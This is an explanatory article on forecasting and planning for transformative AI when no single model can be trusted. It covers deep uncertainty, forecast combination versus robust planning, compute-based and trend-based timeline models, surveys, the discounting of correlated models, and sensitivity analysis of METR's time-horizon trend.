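# Forecasting and Planning for Transformative Technology with Many Models

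## Deep uncertainty and what a single model leaves out

Forecasting and planning with many models is a way of preparing for the future when nobody has a single model they can trust. A model here is any explicit set of assumptions used to predict the future from present knowledge, whether an equation, a computer simulation, or a rule of thumb such as "inventions like this come along about once a century". The forecaster applies several models to the same question and compares their predictions. The planner then either merges the predictions into one forecast or looks for a course of action that works acceptably under all of them. Statisticians, climate scientists, policy analysts and decision theorists each developed parts of the practice.

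Much of the current interest in deep uncertainty concerns transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters' models of when it will arrive disagree by decades, and nobody can yet check any of them against the event.

### Risk, Knight's uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The term "deep uncertainty" belongs to policy analysis. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a book from the American research organisation RAND, use it for a state in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

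1. the right conceptual models of how the main forces shaping the future relate to each other;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, its current introduction to the subject, keeps all three parts with small changes of wording. Deep uncertainty can come from either not knowing or not agreeing, so a committee faces it when members disagree on a date for transformative AI, even if each feels sure of their own. The third part would remain even with perfect foresight, since two people who accept the same forecast of lost jobs and cured diseases can still rank the outcomes differently.

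The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), reserved the word "risk" for situations where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation (as with dice) or from past statistics. A fire insurer, for example, does not know which houses will burn next year, but knows from its records roughly how many in ten thousand will. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations where people do not know the distribution. He thought this was usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique", so nobody can form a group of instances.

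Knight conceded that the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct when only a single case is at issue. People put a number on their opinion anyway, he wrote, and feel about it as they would about any other odds. A sceptic could use this concession to reject the whole distinction and argue that we should simply state a probability for transformative AI and act on it.

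That reply has some force for one person deciding alone, but much less for a decision with many parties, which is the usual case in policy. Lempert and colleagues point out that contending parties will pick the subjective probabilities that best support the policy they already favour. In climate policy, the evidence might bring scientists close enough to agreement on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases to convince any reasonable party. No comparable agreement is in reach on the chance that new technology will make it much cheaper to cut emissions. A single probability for such a breakthrough reflects the choice of whoever supplied it at least as much as any evidence.

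Deep uncertainty is therefore wider than Knight's uncertainty, which mainly concerns the missing probabilities in the second item of the list. People can lack probabilities and still agree completely on how something works and what they want from it. Deep uncertainty is also a matter of degree. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel describe a scale from complete certainty to total ignorance, with five levels in between, and deep uncertainty falls well short of total ignorance. An analyst may have no idea which technology will dominate in thirty years but still know a good deal about how successful technologies spread, and that knowledge rules out many imaginable futures.

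### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the model

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model whose form the forecaster takes as given. Model uncertainty is doubt about the form itself: which variables belong in it, which equations connect them, and what background theory justifies the equations.

Suppose a town wants to know when its reservoir will run dry. The water is 600 centimetres deep, and the engineer assumes it falls by the same amount every day. Her gauge is poor, so the daily fall could be from 2 to 3 centimetres, which means the water would last between 200 and 300 days. That range is her parameter uncertainty, and a better gauge would shrink it.

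Now suppose that a crack in the dam is widening, so that the daily fall grows by 1% each day. With a first day's fall of 2 centimetres, the water lasts about 140 days; with 3 centimetres, it lasts about 110. This range does not overlap the old one. The engineer could have tried a thousand values between 2 and 3 in her first equation and reported every result, and the town would still have run out of water two months before her earliest date. A more accurate gauge would not have helped either, because she needed a second model, or at least the suspicion that the first might be wrong.

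*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, lists both kinds of uncertainty, along with uncertainty about the data, as reasons why choosing a single "best" model can mislead. Both are severe in forecasts of advanced AI. Biological Anchors, an influential model that the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, takes the computing power of the human brain as a reference point and estimates when developers will be able to afford a comparable amount for training an AI system. Its parameter uncertainty is very large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which assesses this model and others, reports that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude and that modest changes in the brain's assumed efficiency can move the forecast by decades.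 (Language models drafted most of that paper's text under the direction of the researchers, who checked and revised it.)

The same model also depends on the step from "as much computing power as a brain" to "as capable as a person", which Sarma and colleagues describe as assumed and not demonstrated. Doubt about that step is model uncertainty. A wider probability distribution for the brain's computing power does not express this doubt, because every value in the distribution depends on the same questionable step. Model uncertainty is the main thing a single model leaves out, because its error bars, however wide, cover only the doubts that its builder could express as numbers within it.

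### Why transformative technology is a hard case

If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a few hundred days, anyone can check whether it rained on about 70% of them. Nobody can check forecasts of transformative AI's arrival this way, because it is a single future event and no forecaster or model has a track record of predicting it. This is an extreme case of what Knight called uncertainty, where there is no group of similar instances from which to estimate a probability.

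The available substitutes for a track record are weak. Forecasters have results on short-term, well-defined questions, such as whether an AI system will pass a given score on a test by a given year, but no one knows whether skill on those carries over to a vague question decades away. In an analysis cited by Sarma and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 earlier predictions of advanced AI and could not tell the experts' predictions apart from those of non-experts, or from older ones that had already failed. It is also unclear whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who understand the technology, or to people with a proven talent for forecasting, who mostly do not.

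Forecasts also depend on how the target is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation is a separate event because it also requires firms to put the machines to work, but that alone does not easily explain a gap of 69 years. Even for a single definition, the wording of the question could move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues write about artificial general intelligence, which they define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people across a wide range of fields. That definition sets a threshold of capability, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, and years could pass between the two. Planners therefore need to check that models are forecasting the same event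 before comparing them.

Forecasts of technology can also change the events they predict, because investors, engineers and governments respond to them. The standard example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The American semiconductor industry based its technology roadmaps on it, and firms planned their research to keep pace with it. Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of early transformative AI may likewise attract money and talent and bring the date forward, or it may alarm regulators and push the date back.

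This feedback makes some of the usual tests of a model less reliable. If a model predicts that the technology will arrive in 2030, and alarmed governments respond by slowing development so that it arrives in 2040, the model was wrong about the date but may have been right about everything else. A forecast may also come true because it attracted investment. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors are likely to lean the same way. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than the number who agree would suggest.

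Governments, companies and charities still have to make decisions despite this uncertainty. They are committing money and writing rules now, and doing nothing also has consequences. *AI under great uncertainty* argues that public policy on AI consists of decisions of this kind.

### Two responses that people often confuse

People who distrust a single model usually say that they want to "use several models". They can mean two quite different things by this.

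One way to use many models is to combine them into a better forecast. The idea goes back at least to 1906, when the scientist Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition was very close to the truth. Its modern form dates from 1969, when J. M. Bates and Clive Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to set its weight. The combined forecasts could have a lower mean-square error (the average of the squared errors) than either set alone. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, traces the start of the field to their work and to D. J. Reid's work of 1968 and 1969.

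In *The Combination of Forecasts* (reprinted in Granger, 2001), Bates and Granger argued against picking the best forecast and discarding the other when the goal is accuracy. They thought this practice made sense for someone trying to understand a process, but it sacrifices accuracy because the discarded forecast nearly always holds useful information. That forecast may use variables that the better one ignores, or assume a different relationship between the same variables. They noted that combining only sometimes beats the better forecast in the second case. Wang and colleagues consider it well established that combined forecasts improve, on average, on the models that go into them. But that evidence comes from quantities such as sales, growth and unemployment, where forecasters can compare their forecasts with outcomes. Bates and Granger used past errors to set their weights, and no such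 errors are available for transformative AI.

Planning with many models can also mean looking for a plan that works tolerably whichever model is right, without combining the models. This approach developed at RAND in the 1990s. In 1993 Steven Bankes proposed that analysts who lack a trustworthy model should stop treating their best guess as a stand-in for the real system, and should run many versions to learn what would follow if each were correct. He called this exploratory modelling. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* credits a 1996 paper by Bankes and Robert Lempert with extending this to choosing policies. Bankes, Lempert and Steven Popper then developed the method in a 2003 book.

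They were reacting against "predict-then-act", their name for predicting the outcomes of each option, weighting them by probability, and choosing the option with the best average. Lempert and colleagues grant that this is the only logically consistent approach where its assumptions hold. But they argue that the assumptions don't hold for the distant future, and that a plan optimized for a best guess can fail when the guess is wrong. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, also claims that under deep uncertainty, advice based on predictions can often undermine trust as well as harm decisions. Lempert is a founder of the rival method, so it is fair to discount this claim somewhat.

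Averaging forecasts to make a prediction is very different from using them to test a plan, as an 1893 newspaper exercise shows. The American Press Association asked 74 well-known commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. One foresaw businesses communicating by electric transmission, and another thought three hours would be a long day's work. Nobody at the time could have known which predictions would prove accurate, and averaging the 74 essays would have been meaningless. But a planner could have asked how a proposed railway or school system would fare in each of the worlds the essays described. Lempert and colleagues call a collection used this way a "challenge set". It is useful if one member is close enough to the real future to expose a weakness in the plan, even if most of the others are nonsense that would distort an average.

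*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* reports that a fully probabilistic analysis and RAND's method gave similar recommendations on whether the Port of Los Angeles should invest in protection against rising seas. The probabilistic analysis started from the best scientific estimates and calculated the expected savings from the investment. RAND's method started from the investment, identified the conditions under which it would pay off and how probable those conditions would have to be, and only then used the science to assess whether they were that probable. In other studies, the two approaches have led to considerably different strategies.

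### A funder with three models

An invented example with made-up percentages illustrates the methods. A research funder wants to prepare for transformative AI and has three models of when it will arrive. Model A extends recent trends in what AI systems can do. Model B works from inputs such as computing power. Model C uses historical base rates, that is, how often technologies of comparable reach have appeared.

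| Model | 2027–2030 | 2031–2040 | After 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: trend extrapolation | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| B: inputs such as computing power | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| C: historical base rates | 5% | 20% | 75% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so the last column includes the chance that transformative AI never arrives. The probability of arrival by the end of 2040 is 85% under Model A, 60% under Model B and 25% under Model C. The gap is proportionally wider for the years up to 2030, where Model A's probability is ten times Model C's.

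The three rows differ because the models have different forms. Each model already includes parameter uncertainty. Model B, for example, spreads its probability over three periods partly because its builders are unsure how much computing power transformative AI requires. Even if they knew that figure, they would still not know whether Model A's trends will continue, or whether the history used in Model C is a fair guide to a technology without close precedent.

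To get a better forecast, the funder has to combine the three rows into one, which means weighting the models without any past errors to go by. It can keep the rows separate if it instead wants a plan that works whichever model is right. It would then work out how probable arrival by 2030 must be before quick grants do more good than a research institute that takes ten years to build, and check which models give at least that probability.

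## Assembling models that can fail in different ways

The funder's three models all give dates for the same event, transformative AI. Published forecasts rarely share a definition of the event, and many rely on the same data and assumptions under different names. Before combining forecasts or testing plans against them, a forecaster has to make them refer to one event and then work out how much separate evidence they contain.

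### Making the models forecast the same event

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when AI can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The 2023 medians were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. AI Impacts published a new round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports new medians of 2042 and 2098, which are both earlier than in 2023 but still 56 years apart.

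The gap is odd because the two definitions describe nearly the same thing. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to deployment, but in both questions AI Impacts asks only whether such machines could be built, not whether they would be adopted. According to Portfolio, the survey researchers do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the form of the questions may explain part of it.

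The 56-year gap between the medians seems to arise because researchers answer differently when they think about jobs than when they think about tasks. If so, at least one of the medians is a poor guide to what they would conclude on reflection. The gap is therefore not a forecast of a 56-year delay between two events, and averaging the medians would give 2070, which is not a forecast for either event.

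To avoid this, the forecaster has to write down the event first and then adjust each model to forecast it. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: an AI system with the relevant ability exists somewhere, people use it widely, and its effects on the economy or on security become measurable. Transformative AI belongs to the third stage, whereas most technical forecasts concern the first. Converting a first-stage forecast into a third-stage one means adding an uncertain delay. American factories took two to four decades to gain much productivity from electricity, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

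In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts capability and adoption separately. He gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034, and a 50% chance that less than ten years will then pass before AI actually does half of those jobs. The funder similarly allowed time for adoption by moving Model A's dates later before putting them in the table, because the model's trends concern what AI systems can do.

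Forecasts of the same event can also assume different conditions. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, announced in August 2026 that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it. The group had not made this clear before, and some of its forecasters had been assuming the opposite of what its documentation implied. Anyone comparing these dates with a forecast that allows for political delay first has to move them later.

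Forecasting is easier when the target is precise. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes a rare success from 1995, when Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the rising ratings of chess programs in their AI textbook and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. General intelligence has no agreed equivalent of chess ratings. But a planner who forecasts something easy to measure must also forecast how it relates to the thing that matters.

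### Models that start from computing power

Cotra's Biological Anchors model compares the computation needed to train a transformative system with the computation a developer can afford. Cotra estimated the amount needed from several biological reference points, ranging from the computation a brain performs in one human lifetime to the computation evolution performed in producing brains. She assumed that this amount falls over time as algorithms improve, while the amount a developer can afford grows as chips get cheaper and spending rises. The forecast date is the first year a developer can afford the computation needed. Since both amounts are uncertain, the model gives a probability for each year, with a median of about 2050.

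In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that analysts who put newer trends into computing-based models now get central estimates around 2030, because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than the original models assumed. Cotra's model could give dates that are too early, because it relies on an unproven link between computing power and ability. Its dates would be too late if developers found a method that was not based on biology and needed far less computing power.

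Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop. He divided research and development into many tasks and assumed that AI can do a growing share of them as its "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) rises. Each newly automated task speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute and lets AI automate more tasks. The crucial input is how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of the tasks than to do the first fifth of them. If the difference is small, AI helps only modestly for a long period, and then change is rapid. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI around 2040. In its results, going from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can replace researchers might take only a few years.

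Davidson's loop stalls if research depends on something that extra AI labour cannot supply. Experiments take time and use chips, so an AI company with a million automated researchers might still have to wait for results and for more chips. Sarma and colleagues report that some researchers think such bottlenecks could put a decade or more between AI that fully automates research and AI that far exceeds people.

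Economic growth models extend the loop to the whole economy. The main example is GATE, which the research institute Epoch AI released in 2025. In the model, investors pay for chips and training, and the resulting effective compute determines what share of the economy's tasks AI can do. Automation raises output, which leaves more to invest. With median settings, GATE gives 2034 for artificial general intelligence. Growth models come closest to forecasting transformative AI itself, because they estimate economic output as well as AI's abilities. This also makes their forecasts depend on continued funding. If investors lose patience, or regulators keep AI out of hospitals and courts, the loop weakens even if the technology works as predicted.

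### Models that extend a trend

A forecaster can extrapolate a trend in AI capabilities without estimating how much computation intelligence needs. The trend most commonly used is in the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR measures. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

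To get a date from this, the forecaster has to decide what time horizon the milestone requires. Suppose the best system has a horizon of 10 hours. If automating AI research takes a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work, that is four doublings away, or 28 months. If it takes 2,000 hours, about a year of work, the wait is nearly four and a half years. AI Futures Project considers this dependence on the chosen horizon a serious weakness of the method, and is unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough. Its forecasters also see strong disagreement about whether the doublings will get faster.

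The choice of tasks also matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's set of tasks. On the tasks that AI companies do internally, horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's set. So the horizon for easily checked work is 40 to 60 times the horizon for ordinary company work. That gap is between five and six doublings, so a forecaster who fits the trend perfectly but picks the wrong tasks could be wrong by a little over three years at the seven-month pace.

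AI Futures Project now prefers to extend a different trend, coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The group uses it to forecast when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimates that uplift is now 2, that each doubling takes five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and puts the automated coder around May 2028.

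The starting figure of 2 is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in an internal survey, but employees of an AI company may well overstate how much its product helps them. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would move Kokotajlo's date about a year later.

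Revenue is a third trend, and the crudest way to extrapolate it is to assume that it keeps growing at the same rate. An industry that earned $20 billion a year and quadrupled its revenue every year would pass $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, in a little over six years. Every fast-growing industry so far has levelled off long before that. People who take the calculation seriously reply that AI could in principle do any kind of work, so its revenue has no obvious ceiling.

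AI Futures Project uses a more careful version, which relates the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many test results. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess what revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Linking revenue to capability lets them allow for a slowdown in building data centres, which a plain trend over time would miss. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers. Much of the answer also comes from the forecasters' judgement. They expect growth to slow, so they assume revenue will grow five- to sevenfold a year, even though Anthropic's has grown tenfold a year for several years.

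### Asking people

Surveys and forecasting platforms collect opinions but reveal little of the reasoning behind them. For its latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. It asks some respondents for the year by which a milestone will have a given chance of happening, and others for the chance that it will happen by a given year. An analyst then has to turn a few points from each person into a full curve and merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. If someone says 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080, many curves pass through or near those points, and they differ a good deal after 2080.

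The result also depends on who answers. Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. A survey with more company researchers would probably have produced an earlier date, but nobody knows whether that date would have been more accurate.

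The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence has also moved, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Sarma and colleagues mention a suspected tendency for forecasters to place advanced AI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. The latest figure fits that pattern but the 2016 answers do not, and the evidence for the pattern comes from a small set of predictions.

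Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions continuously, score them once the answer is known, and react faster than surveys. The Metaculus median for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. However, a platform needs criteria that someone can check, and these usually set a lower bar than the broad idea of general intelligence, which tends to make the dates earlier. On platforms that use markets, distant questions also attract few traders because a bet can tie up money for decades, and with so few traders, one rich participant can shift the price.

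### Current forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Event | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median, early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | AI Futures Project |
| AI Futures Project's model with Brendan Halstead's settings, August 2026 | Automated coder, if development goes as fast as is technically feasible | 70% by January 2030, nearly 90% by January 2035 | AI Futures Project |
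| Computing-based models with newer trends | Artificial general intelligence | Around 2030 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Metaculus median, early 2026 | Artificial general intelligence, by the platform's criteria | About 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers' median, published September 2026 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2042 | Portfolio |
| AI researchers' median, published September 2026 | Machines could do every occupation | 2098 | Portfolio |

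The forecasts in the first and last rows are about seventy years apart, and the answers to two questions in a single survey account for 56 of those years. The top two rows concern only software engineering. A company could automate all its coding while the rest of the economy changed little, so a planner interested in transformative AI has to add time to those two forecasts, possibly a lot.

The dates also become outdated quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the source of Kokotajlo's median, had just moved it forward from late 2029. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November 2026 update from the same group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The 2027 date is for yet another event, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

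### Why counting models misleads

Several models in the table predict that something important will happen around 2030. The number of models making this prediction is informative only if they could have been wrong independently of one another.

Suppose there are n models. Their errors vary equally, with variance s², and each pair of errors has correlation r, where 0 means that one model's error carries no information about the other's and 1 means that they always err together. The variance of the average error is then s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. If there were m fully independent models, the variance of their average error would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that the set is worth:

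m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three models with r = 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent models (3/2). Adding more models with the same r barely helps. Ten are worth about 1.8, and the total stays below 2 however many are added, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows.

Climate scientists have documented this problem. Research centres around the world run global climate models, and people often treat the spread of results as a measure of scientific uncertainty. But the centres borrow from each other's models. Norwegian scientists, for instance, built NorESM on the American CCSM4. *Climate model genealogy* (2013), by Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman, compared the patterns of temperature and rainfall in the models' simulations and grouped similar models together on a branching diagram. Models with shared code tended to sit close together, and most new models closely resembled their own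 predecessors. The paper argued that this dependence makes the spread of results harder to interpret, and that it largely goes unnoticed.

AI forecasters can't copy this method directly, because a date offers far less to compare than a map of the world's rainfall. They can instead trace the family tree by reading how each model works. Davidson's model and GATE both adopted Cotra's approach to estimating how much computation advanced AI needs, so if that approach is badly wrong, all three models are wrong. AI Futures Project's model sets its requirement differently, but it still forecasts progress from the growth of computing power and better algorithms. Sarma and colleagues conclude that computing-based forecasting of general intelligence has "few independent models and modelers". They add that single teams or individuals usually build the influential models, and that nobody has systematically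 tried to reproduce the results.

Surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models seem less independent than Sarma and colleagues claim. They argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in all three. But they also note that prediction markets often move after major AI releases, and trend models use the performance of those same releases as data. Alexander relied partly on METR's graph for his dates, and he also cites AI Futures Project's modelling. His opinion may be a good one, but a forecaster who counts it alongside METR's trend counts some of the same evidence twice.

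The clearest recent case is AI Futures Project's own report, in August 2026, that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently" and became slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, since test results, engineers' productivity and sales are different data, and one of them could easily have given a different date. But each method only sets how much effective compute an automated coder requires, and all three share the rest of the model. The same few people also chose the inputs. Kokotajlo partly deferred to colleagues when he estimated how fast uplift doubles, and another forecaster, Eli Lifland, had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own settings. The group acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing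 views. Agreement among these three methods is stronger evidence than a single method's result, but probably much weaker than agreement among three fully independent ones.

The funder can apply the formula to its own models. Models A and B both depend on computing power continuing to grow, so the funder puts the correlation between their errors at 0.7. Model C uses only historical base rates, so it has less in common with them, but a war or a worldwide ban could delay transformative AI far beyond the dates in all three. The funder therefore puts the correlation between C's errors and those of each other model at 0.4. When the correlations differ, r can be their average, which here is 0.5, so the three models are worth 1.5 independent ones. The funder has to guess the correlations because there are no past errors from which to estimate them, but a rough guess is better than counting the models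 as if their errors were uncorrelated.

### A test for adding a model

Now suppose someone offers the funder a fourth model. To judge how useful it would be, the funder lists what would make each existing model fail, then checks whether the new model's forecast would still hold in each case.

Computing power could stop growing because of shortages of chips, electricity or money. This would undermine Model B, and very likely Model A as well. Test results could also stop reflecting useful work, perhaps because developers train their systems to pass the tests. A model built on time horizons would then fail, but one built on revenue might not, because customers have their own reasons to notice when a product is no use to them. The revenue model would still fail if computing power stopped growing, because companies without enough chips can neither train better systems nor serve more customers.

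If a model based on revenue had an average correlation of 0.5 with the other three, the set would be equivalent to 1.6 independent models instead of 1.5. A fourth model whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs would raise the figure to about 2.3. A model based on corporate spending on AI would fail along with the forecasts that persuaded firms to invest. Firms that invest hundreds of billions of dollars presumably expect a return, but as Sarma and colleagues point out, the biggest spenders are often the firms that publish the boldest forecasts, and some may be spending mainly out of fear that a rival will develop the technology first.

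A more valuable addition would be a model in which present methods cannot reach the goal, however much computing power developers use. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, argues that language models do not understand the physical world and cannot plan, and that human-level AI needs a different design. None of the computing or trend models described above represents this view, since all of them assume that progress continues along roughly its present path. A model of how long researchers might take to find and develop a new approach would be very rough, but its errors would have different causes from those of the other models.

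A new model needs some evidence in its favour as well as its own ways of being wrong. A horoscope's errors would be independent of those of every model on the funder's list, but it would add nothing, because there is no reason to think its dates are related to the event. The funder decides that the revenue trend has evidence in its favour but not enough of its own ways of being wrong, so it treats the trend as another version of Model A and keeps its list at three.

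## Testing how far a forecast depends on its assumptions

Each row of the funder's table depends on assumptions that could reasonably have been different. Before combining the rows, the funder can run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing those assumptions to see how far the dates move. It can explore parameter uncertainty by varying the inputs one at a time or all together, but it has to change the form of the model to explore model uncertainty.

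Model A, the trend extrapolation, is the easiest of the three to test. METR publishes its time-horizon data, and both METR and outsiders have reanalysed it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each. They fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so for each system METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task:

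chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and METR chooses h and β to match the system's results as closely as possible. σ turns any number into a probability, and turns 0 into 50%, so the chance of success is 50% when t equals h. This makes h the system's time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 12-hour time horizon describes how hard a task is, and that AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. A system with that horizon may therefore not be able to work alone for 12 hours.

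Kwa and colleagues got the seven-month doubling time by fitting a trend to the horizons of leading systems against their release dates. The examples below start from a horizon of 12 hours, roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that METR added to its results in February 2026.

### Varying one input

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, a working month. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings. That is 15 months if each doubling takes 4 months, and 27 months if each takes 7.

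The starting horizon matters less than the doubling time. If the true horizon today is 6 hours instead of 12, reaching the target takes one more doubling, which adds 4 or 7 months depending on the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues made the same comparison starting from o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. On the past trend, a one-month horizon was 4.8 years away. If each doubling took twice as long, that would add another 4.8 years, but halving the starting horizon would add only 0.6 years.

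Varying one input at a time takes little work and shows which input is most worth researching further, but the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others. The same mistake about the starting horizon shifts the forecast by 4 months if doublings are fast and by 7 months if they are slow. A forecaster who varies only the starting horizon will see only one of those effects.

### Varying all the inputs together

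The usual remedy is a Monte Carlo simulation. The forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of values for each input, randomly draws a value for each, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution of dates, including those produced by unlucky combinations of inputs.

Kwa and colleagues ran 10,000 random variations for each source of error they considered. They redrew the sample of tasks, the attempts at each task and the AI systems in the trend. They also changed the statistical settings and multiplied the human completion times by random factors. Their central date for a one-month horizon on software tasks was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

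Two years is a narrow interval for a forecast of this kind, because every run assumed that the long-run trend would continue. The researchers warned that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work, which the calculation left out.

The warning was justified. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, even 7-month doublings would bring the horizon to 167 hours by about May 2028, just before the interval begins. With 4-month doublings, it would reach 167 hours around May 2027, a year earlier. The same paper included an alternative forecast, based only on the 2024 and 2025 trend, that gave a 50% chance of this happening in 2027 or earlier. The researchers had little confidence in that forecast because it relied on only seven AI systems. So far it looks like the better guess, and they could not have produced it by adding random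 variation to the long-run trend, however much they added.

### Changing the form of the model

Now suppose the forecaster also wants to know when the horizon will reach 20,000 hours, which is ten working years. If the first doubling takes d months and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months.

With r = 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so growth speeds up. With r = 1.1, growth slows down. When r = 1, the total is d × n. The target of 20,000 hours is 10.7 doublings away.

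| How the horizon grows from 12 hours | Months to reach 167 hours | Months to reach 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 15 | 43 |
| Doubles every 7 months | 27 | 75 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | 13 | 27 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% more | 17 | 71 |

The shape of the curve hardly affects the forecast date for the working month. The three curves that begin with a 4-month doubling give dates within four months of each other, while the choice between 4-month and 7-month doublings changes the date by a year. For ten working years, the shape matters more than the doubling time. The same three curves give dates up to 44 months apart, compared with 32 months for the two steady rates.

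The accelerating curve also reaches any target, even a million years, within 40 months, because its doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into that period.

A forecaster could easily measure the horizon for another year and still not know which curve is right. By then, the slowing, steady and accelerating curves would reach about 81, 96 and 125 hours, but METR reports that its estimate for a single system has typically been uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, and by more for recent systems.

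The funder can use the table to see what Model A's 50% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 depends on. Suppose society takes two years to put a sufficiently capable AI system to work. If a one-month horizon is enough, all four curves lead to transformative AI before the end of 2030. If it takes a horizon of ten working years, only the accelerating curve gets there in time, around May 2030, and the steady 4-month curve misses by about nine months. The 50% is therefore roughly the funder's probability that a month is enough or that growth accelerates. METR can't measure either of these, at least for now.

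### METR's refits and its choice of tasks

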